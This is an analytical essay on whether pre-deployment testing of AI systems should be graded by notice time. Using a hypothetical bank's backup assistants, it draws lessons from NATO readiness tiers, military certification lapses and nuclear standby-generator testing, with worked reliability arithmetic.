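# Graded pre-deployment verification of AI systems by deployment urgency

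## The question, the terms and three possible answers

Pre-deployment verification is the documented testing that shows an AI system meets a standard for a particular use before anyone relies on it. Most schemes set the amount of testing by how much harm the system could do. Another possibility is to grade testing by urgency, so that a system that may have to start work within the hour gets different advance checks from one its owner can hold back for a month and retest.

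A bank might run its customer-service assistant on a model it rents from an AI vendor. Lee's *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* describes a hypothetical customer abroad whose assistant stops halfway through checking a suspicious transaction because the model behind it is no longer available. Suppose the bank has two backups. Backup A must take over within an hour if the vendor withdraws the main model without warning. Backup B will replace the main model when the vendor retires it on schedule, and the bank will have thirty days to make the switch.

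Vendors do both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company was ordered on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It announced the same day that it was disabling both for every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer who had tested one as a fallback could switch to it. The suspension lasted almost three weeks; *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported its end on 1 July.

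Scheduled retirement is less urgent. In *Model deprecations*, its running list of retirement dates, Anthropic commits to giving at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and advises customers to test replacements well before the retirement date. For Claude Opus 4.5, it gave notice on 23 November 2026 and set retirement for 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later.

### Notice time and the tests on either side of it

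*Notice time* is the time between the decision to use a system and the moment it must work. It is one hour for Backup A and thirty days for Backup B. Whether a notice time is short depends on how long testing takes. If the bank's full test of an assistant takes five days, Backup A is a *short-notice system*, one whose notice time is too short for full testing. It would still be one with three days' notice. Backup B is a *reserve system*, one that the bank keeps out of use and has enough notice time to test, repair where it fails and test again.

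*Standing verification* is the testing the bank does in advance and repeats while the system is on standby. An *activation check* is the testing it does during the notice time, after deciding to switch. For Backup A, the activation check can hardly take more than a few minutes, enough to confirm that the model responds, that it is the version the bank tested, and that it answers a dozen known questions correctly. Standing verification has to cover everything else. For Backup B, the bank can leave most of the testing until activation.

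A *readiness tier* is a class of systems or units defined by notice time and the checks it requires. The bank might define a one-hour tier that requires a full test every month and after every change, plus a ten-minute check on activation. Its thirty-day tier might require a full test once a year and another on activation. Armed forces have long sorted their units in roughly this way. A *maturity scale*, by contrast, measures how far a technology has been developed and tested, whatever its notice time. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) proposes one for combat systems.

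The aim of this testing is *verified readiness*, meaning documented, still-valid test evidence that a system meets its standard for a stated use. Keeping the evidence valid is the hard part. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on outside bodies that check AI products, warns that one-off checks become outdated as systems change.

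A backup can stop working even if nobody touches it, and the Anthropic list has examples. A bank that chose Claude Opus 4.1 as Backup A in the spring of 2026, and then forgot about it, would have had no backup after 5 August, because requests to a retired model fail. The company has also dropped "temperature", a setting that many developers used to control how varied a model's answers are. Under the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, a request that still includes the setting returns an error. Software that passed every test in September could therefore fail after a routine upgrade, even if the model had not changed. Owners can calculate how often they must repeat a test to catch such failures, using arithmetic that engineers worked out for standby equipment long before AI.

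Having a plan falls far short of verifying that it works. A commentator in American Banker lists measures in banks' continuity plans, such as manual reviews, fallback queues and rerouting rules, and asks how sure the banks are that any of them work.

Notice time also depends on the use, not on the model. The same model can be one bank's Backup A and another bank's Backup B. So a developer cannot assign a readiness tier at release that holds for every use, and whoever depends on the system has to assign it. *Key Institutional Considerations* similarly argues that the need for outside verification in general depends more on the deployment context than on the model alone.

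### Urgency foreseen and unforeseen

Backup A's urgency is known in advance. The bank does not know the date, but it knows that the call may come and that it will then have an hour. It has months beforehand to test the backup without delaying anyone.

Suppose a second bank never chose a backup. On the evening of 12 June its assistant stops working, and an engineer offers to connect a rival company's model, which nobody at the bank has ever tried on customers' questions. This urgency is unplanned, and no standing verification exists. Each hour of testing extends the outage by an hour, and the bank has to choose between an untested system and none.

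Modern software makes the second situation easy to fall into. IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?* quotes Sahil Agarwal, a security specialist who would like customers to be able to switch to a new vendor "in a matter of seconds". After the June order, experts in TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks* likewise advised companies to keep alternatives that they can swap in while their systems are running. This is sensible advice about infrastructure, but if the switch takes seconds and the test takes five days, companies will be strongly tempted to switch first. Estela Lauricella-Thota of the consultancy Cognizant, whom IT Brew also interviewed, adds the missing step, which is to write the continuity plan and then test it.

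The same government order created planned urgency for one customer and unplanned urgency for another because of what each had done beforehand. Such preparation is not always possible, since no hospital can already have a tested tool for diagnosing a new disease when it appears.

### Three answers

**Stricter advance checks for short-notice systems.** Backup B can fail harmlessly either in storage or during its thirty days of activation checks. Backup A has only its standing tests in storage, so customers will encounter any fault those tests miss. The standing tests should therefore catch whatever a month of activation checks would have caught, which means more test cases, more frequent runs and probably a higher pass mark.

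Suppose the bank tolerates one misrouted fraud report in 100 in live use. Backup B can be held in reserve at three in 100, since there will be time to fix it before it goes live. Backup A has to meet the limit every day of the year. Its last test is always some days or weeks old, so a careful bank would require perhaps one in 200 at test time, to allow for drift.

Risk specialists already use margins like this. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends "safety buffers", sized to the possible measurement error, to keep borderline systems from being placed in too low a risk class. The paper does not apply the idea to notice time, but old evidence can be treated as another source of error.

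- Counterpoint: this is expensive, and the bank may never use the system it keeps testing. If the bar is too high, the bank may leave the slot empty. A sudden withdrawal then becomes unplanned urgency, which is worse than a backup with a slightly lower pass mark.

**One possible answer is to apply the same standard at the moment of use and vary only the timing of tests.** A customer who loses money to a misrouted report is harmed just as much whether or not the bank had a month to prepare the backup. On this view, the standard depends on the possible harm, so it is one in 100 for both backups. Notice time affects only when the bank must gather its evidence. Nobody can then get a looser standard by putting a system in another readiness tier.

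- Counterpoint: the bank cannot observe Backup A at the moment of use. It has last week's test. If it counts that test as good as new, Backup A is in practice held to less than Backup B. If it demands a margin for age, it is already doing most of what the stricter answer asks.

Much of the disagreement between these two answers is therefore about how quickly evidence goes out of date. Even with fresh evidence, an advocate of stricter checks would want a margin for Backup A because nobody will have time to repair it, while an advocate of the single standard would not. The single standard requires the second bank to leave its untested rival model off.

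**Lighter checks under urgency.** Delay has victims too. While the second bank tests, customers cannot report fraud. Let *p* be the chance that the untested system fails badly, *q* the smaller chance after testing and repair, *H* the harm from such a failure, *D* the harm from each day without the system and *t* the days that testing takes. Leaving aside the price of the tests, waiting is worth it only if

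(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *D* × *t*.

Suppose a bad failure would hurt 1,000 customers, testing cuts its chance from 10% to 2%, and the outage hurts 20 customers a day. Testing then spares 80 customers from harm on average. If testing takes three days, the outage hurts 60 customers in the meantime, and the bank should wait. If it takes five days, the outage hurts 100, and the bank should switch on the untested model. Officials who accept this reasoning can grant a *waiver*, which is official permission to skip a requirement, or an *interim approval*, which is time-limited or conditional permission to use a system before its checks are complete.

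- Counterpoint: *p* is the number that the missing test would have supplied. Whoever wants the system switched on has to guess it, under pressure, and will tend to guess low.
- Counterpoint: if pleading urgency reliably brings lighter checks, the bank that prepared has paid for its tests and the bank that didn't prepare gets excused from them.

The inequality also shows why the kind of urgency matters so much. Testing a standby system in quiet months delays nothing, so *D* × *t* is zero and the only drawback of the tests is their price. The case for lighter checks is strong in some unplanned emergencies but seems very weak for Backup A.

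Caputo and colleagues come closest to supporting this third answer, but they do not fully support it. They want risk managers to count the benefits society loses when a system is not deployed. However, they find those benefits too diffuse and too hard to compare with harms at present, so they advise focusing risk tiers on harm until measurement improves.

### Tiers by risk and tiers by notice time

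That Oxford memo is also a good guide to what "tier" usually means in AI governance. Its risk tiers are categories of expected harm, and each one fixes in advance which precautions follow. The memo proposes four tiers ("acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable"), with numerical boundaries where possible. In its example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5% might both be unacceptable. Developers would assign a system to a tier before training, based on forecasts of its abilities, and reassess it at checkpoints during training, after training, and after release if new attackers or new techniques make it more dangerous. Time is not a factor in choosing the tier or its precautions.

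The two gradings can cut across each other, as the same bank's systems show:

| | One hour's notice | Thirty days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Low expected harm** | Backup that gives branch opening hours | Replacement for a model that drafts newsletters |
| **High expected harm** | Backup that handles fraud reports | Replacement for a model that scores loan applications |

The row sets how good the system has to be, and the column sets how much of the proof the bank must have before the call comes. Notice time needs its own column because an assessor who never asks about it will not count it. A thorough estimate of harm could arguably include short notice already, since hurried staff make more mistakes and no one has time for repairs, and Caputo and colleagues do want estimates to cover the conditions of deployment as well as the model's abilities.

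*Staged release* is easy to confuse with readiness tiers. It means releasing a system in steps and using evidence from each step to decide on the next. The Australian Government's *Statement 35*, for instance, suggests giving a new AI system to a subset of users, or splitting traffic between the old and new versions, to find problems before full deployment.

An *access tier* is a class of users who get the same model as others but with different capabilities or safeguards. For example, TechTarget reported that on 26 June 2026 the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while other customers still had no access.

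Staged release takes time, which Backup A won't have once it is needed. But the bank could do it beforehand by sending a small share of ordinary traffic to Backup A all year round, which would be a fairly good form of standing verification.

### Whether any AI rule already does this

A search of publications up to November 2026 found no AI rule or proposal that sets verification by notice time, though one may exist. The schemes it found grade by other criteria. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) sorts checks by their type and by the part of the system they examine. The criteria in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include whether the law requires outside assessment before use and reassessment afterwards. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the supply of frontier models "without delay" and also requires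 rigorous testing.

The closest match is the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators issued on 17 April 2026. The guidance says that banks generally validate a model before its first use, but that "an urgent business need" may lead them to use it sooner. In that case a bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. This is a mild version of the third answer, with compensating controls in place of the missing tests. The guidance does not distinguish between urgency that a bank could have planned for and urgency that it couldn't. It is also unenforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover the assistant in the example.

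Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, does cover AI in its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. Under the guideline, a model's risk rating determines how often and how deeply a bank reviews it. Banks must also plan for a model becoming unavailable, and should keep retired models for a time as a benchmark or fallback. They may add requirements based on other criteria, as long as they still meet the risk-based ones. A Canadian bank could make notice time one of those criteria, though OSFI does not ask for it.

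## Armed forces: readiness tiers set by notice time

NATO sorts its forces by notice time. The NATO Force Model is a framework for deciding which national units the alliance's top commander in Europe could call on in peacetime, crisis or war. Allied leaders agreed to create it in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in July 2024 it replaced the smaller NATO Response Force.

The notice times below come from NATO's description of the model. The troop numbers come from a 2022 NATO infographic cited by the Atlantic Council, a think tank. The Bundeswehr (the German armed forces) gives the same numbers in *NATO Allied Reaction Force*.

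| Tier | Notice time | Troops planned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 10 days | About 100,000 |
| 2 | 10 to 30 days | About 200,000 more |
| 3 | 30 to 180 days | About 500,000 more |

This was a big step up. The earlier arrangement provided 40,000 troops at 15 days' notice, according to CSIS's *What Happened at NATO’s Madrid Summit?*

It is harder to say how many troops meet these times. In AFP's *NATO says over 300,000 troops now on high readiness* (2024), an unnamed alliance official said that offers, meaning forces that allies had told NATO were available, "comfortably" exceeded the 300,000 wanted within 30 days. NATO's *The Secretary General's Annual Report 2024* (2025) put high-readiness forces at 500,000, which seems to be a count for the first two tiers and not the 500,000 planned for Tier 3. Allies declare, report and verify the state of their forces through NATO's Readiness Process,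 but much of the information still comes from the country that owns the unit.

The tiers appear not to have changed since, but the list of units available to fill them has. On 3 June 2026 the United States signalled that in a crisis it would no longer supply an aircraft carrier and its support ships, refuelling planes and dozens of fighter jets, AP's *NATO chief downplays US military cutbacks as top commander makes backup plans* (2026) reported. US and German media put the fighter cut at a third of the 150 jets set aside for NATO, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US not 'pulling away' from allies by cutting NATO commitments* (2026).

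The cut was to pledges, so no aircraft had to move. Secretary general Mark Rutte told reporters on 18 June that it took effect immediately, according to *Рюте* (2026), a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. At a press conference the day before, transcribed by NATO (2026), he said that other allies had filled some gaps completely and some nearly, but that other gaps needed more work. A country can withdraw a unit from a tier overnight, but the country that takes over the slot may need months to get another unit ready.

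### From training to expiry

Certification is easiest to follow in the Allied Reaction Force, a multinational force within the model that must be ready within ten days of an alert. Countries take turns leading its components, such as land, sea or special operations, typically for a year, according to NATO's *Allied Reaction Force (ARF)*. Each country must qualify before its turn begins.

Training and evaluation come first. Britain was to lead the special operations component from July 2026. In January, just over 200 people took part in a two-week Royal Air Force test of whether its part of the force could deploy Chinook helicopters and support reconnaissance and raids. The component's deputy commander said his headquarters "had to meet over 850 performance measures", according to Defence Industry Europe's *Exercise Hyperion Storm validates RAF special operations readiness ahead of UK leadership*.

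A large headquarters can take far longer to evaluate. NATO's land command spent more than nine months evaluating a British-led corps headquarters that qualified for a NATO role in 2020, according to DVIDS's *Allied Rapid Reaction Corps declared combat ready*. The final assessment was a computer-aided exercise with more than 1,000 of the corps' personnel and supporting staff from 21 countries.

Steadfast Dagger, the certifying exercise for the 2026 reaction force, began on 25 November 2025. It was a command-post exercise, in which staffs work through a simulated crisis without moving whole formations of troops. Joint Warfare Centre's *Exercise STEADFAST DAGGER 2025 Begins* (2025) lists three separate NATO bodies that scheduled, conducted and directed it, so the headquarters being tested did not set their own test.

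The certificate was for a stated use, which Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command in charge of modernisation, described as operations that combine land, sea, air and other forces outside the top commander's home area. Defending Europe itself is a different job, and the force's headquarters rehearsed separately for security in the Euro-Atlantic area in May 2026, according to NRDC-ITA's *Steadfast Deterrence 2026* (2026).

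Testing continues after standby begins. In June 2026, for example, the headquarters spent three days talking through how it would move and supply the force, partly to verify that it could deploy quickly, according to NRDC-ITA's *Eagle Enablement 26 Enhanced Logistics Planning and Readiness* (2026). This is standing verification in the same sense as for the bank's Backup A. When the turn ends, the next country's headquarters takes over with a new certificate.

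The evidence can still get quite old. Army Recognition's *UK validates Chinook helicopter assault lift group for NATO Allied Reaction Force* (2026) dates the British air test to January and the start of the lead role to July. If Britain holds the role for the usual year, the January results will be about 17 months old by the end, unless later exercises update them.

Command-post exercises also leave out much of what could go wrong. NATO activated the reaction force in July 2024, after a major joint exercise that May. About 200 people from its headquarters then trained in the Balkans in September. The force first practised a large-scale deployment in early 2025, with 10,000 personnel and 1,500 vehicles, according to NATO's *The Secretary General’s Annual Report 2025* (2026). By then it had been on standby for about half a year.

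### What a lower tier can put off

According to NATO's public description, forces in the model are subject to verification against NATO standards, with no exemption for Tier 3. The description does not list separate checks for each tier. As far as an outsider can tell, this resembles the bank example, where the standard stays the same and only the timing differs.

The clearest published difference between the tiers is whether troops train for a particular war plan. Egmont Institute's *The New Force Model* says NATO aims to assign all Tier 1 and Tier 2 troops to specific geographic defence plans, which they can then train for. A Tier 3 brigade could presumably learn its sector after call-up.

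The rest has to be inferred from the number of days available:

- In Tier 1, a unit has time to recall people, inspect and load equipment, and travel. It needs its evaluation exercise, and any repairs that follow, beforehand.
- A Tier 2 unit could also fill some empty posts, repair vehicles and fit in a two-week test like the British one. It would have little time to retrain if it failed.
- Tier 3 leaves room for weeks of collective training, an evaluation and a second attempt.

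But even six months may be too short for some units. A corps headquarters that needs nine months of evaluation could not complete it from scratch on 180 days' notice, so it would count as a short-notice system even in NATO's slowest tier. Until someone has measured how long the tests take, a tier's label doesn't show what can wait.

### How American commanders rate their units

A NATO tier sets how soon a unit should be ready. The United States also rates each unit's current condition on a scale of C-levels. A C-1 unit has the resources and training for the full wartime mission it was designed for. A C-2 unit can undertake most of that mission, and a C-3 unit can undertake many parts of it. A C-4 unit needs more resources or training before it can undertake the mission, though it might still go to war for a limited task. C-5 is for units that their service has deliberately taken out of action,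 for example to re-equip them.

The C-level is based on four narrower ratings, which cover personnel, the equipment a unit has, the condition of that equipment, and training. The first three are largely counts. In the Army's version, a unit with at least 90% of its required soldiers available gets the top personnel rating, and one with less than 70% gets the bottom one. The overall level normally equals the worst of the four ratings, so a battalion can't make up for missing vehicles by being fully staffed.

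The training rating depends more on the judgment of the commander, who has to assess how well the unit performs its essential tasks. Commanders can also raise or lower the overall rating when they think the formula gives a misleading answer. This is useful because a battalion short of cooks and clerks may still be able to fight, while one with every post filled may have a staff that has never worked together. But a commander who reports poor training is also reporting on his own performance.

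A unit's tier and its C-rating have to be read together. A Tier 1 unit at C-3 has known gaps to close within the ten days it has to deploy, while a Tier 3 unit at C-3 may be at exactly the level of readiness its government wants.

### The case for and against tiered readiness

Political scientist Richard Betts set out the trade-offs in *Military Readiness* (1995). He argued that nobody can say whether a force is ready without answering three questions.

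- **Ready for when?** A force at its peak this year has spent money on fuel, spare parts and exercises that could have bought better equipment for a war in ten years.
- **Ready for what?** A brigade trained for peacekeeping may be unready for a tank battle.
- **Readiness of what?** A few excellent battalions do not make a ready army if the ships to carry them are in dry dock.

Betts also distinguished operational readiness, meaning how quickly existing units can perform at their best, from structural readiness, meaning whether a country has enough units and equipment. With a fixed budget, spending more on one tends to leave less for the other.

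The main argument for tiers is that they save money. Suppose a brigade costs $100 million a year to keep fully ready and $40 million at reduced readiness. Keeping ten brigades fully ready costs $1 billion a year. Keeping three fully ready and seven at reduced readiness costs $580 million, and the army still has all ten. Transport probably couldn't move ten brigades in the first week anyway, so paying for all of them to be ready that week looks wasteful.

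The argument against tiers is that the reduced brigades may take much longer to recover than planned. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, the US Army called up National Guard combat brigades that were supposed to fill out regular divisions. One of them, the 48th Infantry Brigade from Georgia, entered federal service on 30 November 1990. The Army declared it ready for combat on 28 February 1991, the day the fighting stopped.

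The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed these call-ups later in 1991. It found that peacetime training had not adequately prepared the brigades and that their earlier readiness reports had not reliably indicated how much work remained. The Army later aimed to have a new set of Guard brigades ready within 90 days, but GAO reported in 1995 that it was uncertain whether they could meet even that goal.

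Tiering may still be sensible, since the 48th Brigade did become ready and keeping it at full readiness throughout the 1980s would have been expensive. But the evidence suggests that a unit's stated recovery time needs testing. Until an army has called up a Tier 3 brigade and timed it, the recovery time is only an estimate, and the people who supplied it may have had reasons to be optimistic.

### When certificates run out

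Forces kept at high readiness can fall behind on certification. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2017) examined cruisers and destroyers based in Japan, which were among the US ships most likely to be needed immediately. As of June 2017, 37% of their crews' warfare certifications had expired, and more than two-thirds of those had been out of date for at least five months. The share of expired certifications had grown more than fivefold since GAO's 2015 report.

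GAO linked the problem to heavy use. Ships based in the United States had set periods for training and maintenance, while the ships in Japan were so busy that they had little time for either. The units with the shortest notice were therefore missing the checks that short notice makes most necessary. Expiry dates did little good because the Navy could accept the lapse and keep sending the ships out.

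This evidence concerns whether checks were up to date and doesn't prove that any particular crew was unfit. Equipment figures have a similar limit, and Betts's second question applies to them as much as to units. In a 2022 review of 49 types of military aircraft, GAO found that only four had met their annual "mission capable" goals in most of the years from 2011 to 2021, and 26 had not met them in any year. An aircraft counts as mission capable if it can fly and perform at least one of its missions, so even a type that met its goal might have been unready for the mission that mattered.

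### What carries over to AI

The military sequence suits Backup A fairly well. The bank could have someone other than the team that built the assistant evaluate it before it goes on standby. The certificate would list the model version, the task and an expiry date. If it covered handling fraud reports until 30 June, for instance, the bank would need another test before using the same assistant to advise on mortgages.

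The C-level rule of taking the worst score also seems worth copying. An assistant that answers 99% of questions correctly but cannot connect to the bank's customer records isn't ready, and an average would hide that. The Navy's experience suggests deciding in advance what happens on 1 July if nobody has repeated the test, because the expiry date has no effect if Backup A stays on the list regardless.

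High readiness is much cheaper for software than for soldiers because an army has to train and evaluate every battalion separately, while a bank can test one copy of a model and apply most of the result to a thousand identical copies with the same settings. The bank still has to check the connections at each site. It can also test one copy while another serves customers, so it doesn't face the Navy's choice between use and checking. The budget argument for leaving units in a low tier is therefore weaker for AI, at least where the tests cost little to run.

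But identical copies share the same faults. If two battalions each have a 1 in 20 chance of failing at a task and their weaknesses are unrelated, both will fail only 1 time in 400. Real battalions share radios and doctrine, so the true chance of both failing would be higher. If a model has the same 1 in 20 chance of failing, the chance that two copies both fail on the same input stays close to 1 in 20. A bank that responds to a model's failure by starting another copy will therefore probably get the same failure again, whereas a general can send a second battalion with different people in it.

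## Standby equipment: how testing keeps a backup ready

The emergency diesel generators at a nuclear plant are short-notice systems, with much less notice than any army unit. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and many of the systems that remove the heat need electricity. If the grid fails, the generators usually have about ten seconds to start supplying it. That is too little time to test or repair an engine, so the owner has to find any faults beforehand.

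The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked on the reliability of backup generators since the 1970s, when incident reports showed that those at working plants started on only about 94% of attempts. The goal for new plants was 99%, according to the NRC's *Item B-56*, a history of the issue. The NRC later adopted lower minimum targets. Its *Station Blackout* (1988) sets them at 95% reliability per demand (an attempt to use the generator, in a test or for real), and 97.5% at plants with the fewest spare generators. Staff reviewed that guide in June 2026 and found nothing wrong with it, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*, so the targets remain in effect.

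### What plants test and when

The schedule below comes from the NRC's *Application and Testing of Safety-Related Diesel Generators in Nuclear Power Plants* (2007). It is guidance, and a plant may propose another method.

| When | Test |
|---|---|
| Before entering service | At least 25 starts under load without a failure |
| Every 31 days | A start, which may be slow, then at least an hour at 90–100% of rated load |
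| Every 6 months | A fast start from standby |
| Every refuelling, at most 24 months apart | A simulated grid failure, a 24-hour run, a restart while hot and several others |
| Every 10 years | A simultaneous start of all the generators, to find faults they share |

The 25 starts serve the same purpose as the evaluation a military unit passes before its turn on standby. The ten-second limit for a fast start appears in the NRC's model specifications for Westinghouse reactors, which leave the exact figure to each plant. The agency asked for comments on an updated schedule in its *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), but its *Regulatory Analysis* describes the proposed testing as consistent with current practice.

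The monthly start can be slow because fast starts wear out the engine. In 1984 the NRC asked plants to cut back on fast starts from cold, which its staff blamed for premature engine damage. As a result, plants test the fast start, the ability they most need in an emergency, only about twice a year, and a fault that appears only then can stay hidden for six months.

Plants also decide in advance which safeguards to drop in an emergency. A generator normally shuts itself down when it detects a problem such as overheated cooling water. These automatic shutdowns have stopped healthy generators many times, so in an emergency the control system bypasses most of them, keeping a few such as the one that stops an engine from running dangerously fast. Plants test the bypass too. The bank could similarly decide now which of Backup A's automatic cut-offs staff may disable during an outage, and test the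 assistant with those cut-offs disabled. This would still mean lighter checks under urgency, but the bank would have chosen and tested them without time pressure.

When one of a plant's two generators fails a test, the plant typically has 24 hours under the model specifications to rule out a shared cause or test the other generator, and 72 hours to complete the repair. If both are out, it has two hours to restore one. A plant that misses a deadline must take the reactor out of power operation within six hours. The Navy's ships, by contrast, kept operating after their certifications expired.

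### Harm sets the target

In other industries, engineers often work to IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as a valve that shuts automatically when a tank is about to overflow. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that operate at most about once a year, the level depends on the average chance of failure when the call comes. Intertek (2026), a testing company, gives the bands:

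| Level | Average chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

A generator that just meets the NRC's 95% target fails 5% of the time, which would put it in the SIL 1 band. By the same arithmetic as for the two battalions, a pair of generators with unrelated failures would reach SIL 2. This is one reason the NRC cares so much about shared faults.

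The required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on risk. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* calculates the fraction of demands on which a safety function may fail as *h*/*d*, where *d* is how often the function has to act and *h* is how often its owner can tolerate the accident it prevents. Suppose a tank would overflow once every ten years without the valve, and the owner can tolerate one overflow in 2,000 years. The valve may then fail on 0.5% of demands, which is SIL 2.

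This calculation does not use notice time. A valve with two seconds to close and a pump with two days to start get the same level if *h* and *d* are the same for both. Notice time affects only when their owners can test them.

NFPA 110, an American standard for emergency power supplies in buildings, grades speed and harm separately. Under its definitions, reprinted by the generator maker Cummins (2021), a system's "type" is the maximum number of seconds the building may be without power, and its "level" depends on whether a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. This closely resembles the two-way table for the bank's systems. Under these definitions, the requirements for installation, performance and maintenance depend on the level, so a faster type does not by itself require stricter maintenance.

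### The chance of a hidden fault

To work out how often an owner should test a backup, suppose that faults appear at random at a constant rate *r* per month, that each full test finds every fault, and that engineers repair those faults immediately.

Just after a test, nothing is wrong. After *t* months, the chance that a fault has appeared is 1 − *e*^(−*rt*). The call could come at any point between two tests, so the figure that matters is the average of this chance over the whole interval *T*:

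average chance of a hidden fault = 1 − (1 − *e*^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*).

When *rT* is small, this is roughly *rT*/2, because a fault appears, on average, halfway between two tests and stays hidden until the next one. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses this simpler form, taken from IEC 61508, in its *Partial Proof Testing Example*.

In this example, both of the bank's backups have an invented fault rate of 0.02 a month. A fault is anything that stops a backup from doing its job, such as a broken link to customer records. The fault rate is separate from the error rate of a working assistant, such as the one misrouted fraud report in 100 that the bank tolerates.

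| | Backup A (one hour's notice) | Backup B (thirty days' notice) |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests on standby | Monthly | Yearly |
| Average chance of a hidden fault when the call comes | 1.0% | 11.1% |
| Share of faults found and repaired after the call | None | 90% |
| Average chance of a fault at the moment of use | 1.0% | 1.1% |

Both backups meet nearly the same standard when customers start using them, but Backup A needs twelve full tests a year and Backup B needs one. If each test takes five days, Backup A needs 60 days of testing a year, while Backup B needs five, plus another five if it is called into service.

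So the arithmetic supports holding both backups to the same standard and varying only the timing, at least when the bank knows *r*. If the true rate is double the bank's guess, the risk at use roughly doubles for both. But the staff checking Backup B will probably notice more faults than expected, and they have weeks to look further. With Backup A, customers discover the problem first, so the less the bank knows about Backup A's fault rate, the larger its safety margin should be.

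The averages also understate the risk on some days. On the day before its yearly test, Backup B has a 21% chance of containing a fault, and about a 2% chance even after the activation check. The bank might prefer to set its limit for the worst day rather than the average one.

Testing more often eventually becomes impractical. To bring Backup A's average down to 0.1%, the bank would need to test it every three days, but the full test takes five days. The bank would have to shorten the test, make faults rarer or monitor the backup continuously.

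### Faults that the test cannot find

The formula holds only if each test finds every fault. To show what happens when tests miss some, HSE uses the example of a safety valve with a total fault rate of 0.016 a year, in a plant that shuts down for a full test only every four years. The valve's average chance of failure is 0.016 × 4/2, or 3.2%.

Operators can also move the valve part of the way every three months without shutting the plant down. This finds a stuck valve but not one that fails to close completely. Faults that the partial test can find make up a little over half of the total fault rate. The test lowers the average chance of failure to 1.5%, a big improvement for little effort. Testing every hour would only lower it to 1.4%, because the remaining faults can be found only at the four-yearly shutdown. HSE made up these numbers to show the method, but the same limit applies to any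 partial test.

The NRC raised a similar concern in *Information Notice No. 94-19* (1994), warning that an engine might not run long enough in a test to show the effect of cold fuel. Plants often kept their main fuel tanks outdoors, where diesel can thicken in cold weather, but the monthly one-hour test mostly drew on small tanks inside the warmer generator building. In a winter blackout, all the generators could have failed together after passing every monthly test.

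An AI test set can have the same weakness. Suppose the bank's monthly test finds 80% of the kinds of fault that Backup A develops. The other 20% appear at a rate of 0.004 a month and accumulate undetected. The chance that at least one is present is 4.7% after a year and 9.2% after two. Running the same questions every day, or again as an activation check, would not lower either number, so the 90% in Backup B's column is believable only if the bank also runs tests it hasn't run before.

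The bank therefore needs new questions, preferably from recent customer traffic, more than it needs to repeat old ones. It should keep some old ones to check whether the assistant has got worse, but staff who see the same questions every month will tend to adjust the assistant until it passes them.

### How many trials a claim needs

Even a good test has to be run enough times. Suppose the bank wants to claim, at 95% confidence, that its assistant misroutes fewer than one fraud report in 100. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of completing *n* independent trials without a mistake would be 0.99^*n*. This first falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so the bank needs 299 trials with no mistakes. For the stricter limit of one in 200 suggested earlier for Backup A, it needs 598. The required number of trials is roughly three divided by the failure rate.

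By this measure, the 25 starts that a new generator must complete are weak evidence of reliability. They show at 95% confidence only that the generator fails less than about 11% of the time. A generator that failed on one attempt in ten would still have a 7% chance of passing. Showing 95% reliability at the same confidence would take 59 starts without a failure.

The NRC partly makes up for this by tracking reliability over time. Plants calculate each generator's reliability over its last 20, 50 and 100 demands, then compare the plant-wide averages with thresholds of 90%, 94% and 95%, respectively. At one start a month, 100 demands take more than eight years. A diesel engine can easily last that long, but a bank's AI vendor is unlikely to offer the same model for that long.

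Software trials can be much faster. If each trial takes time *d* and the bank can run *k* at once, *n* trials take *n* × *d*/*k*. Some invented cases show when 299 trials fit into the notice time:

| Kind of trial | Time for 299 trials | One hour's notice | Thirty days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software asks a question and scores the answer in 10 seconds | 50 minutes | Just fits | Fits |
| Five reviewers spend 10 minutes on each answer | About 10 working hours | Too long | Fits |
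| Ten branches each try the assistant for a day at a time | 30 days | Too long | Just fits |

A plan that just fits leaves little room for the bank to start again, which it may need to do after a repair. An assistant that misroutes only one report in 200 has just a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a mistake. The bank could allow one mistake, but it would have to decide this before testing starts, and it would then need 473 trials to make the same claim.

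The trials must also be independent. If the bank rewords one question 299 times, it has learned very little about any other question.

### Where AI differs from a diesel engine

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not wear out in storage or in use, so some testing is easier than it is for generators. The bank can rehearse the full one-hour switch to Backup A every month without damaging the model, whereas a plant has to limit how often it fast-starts its generators.

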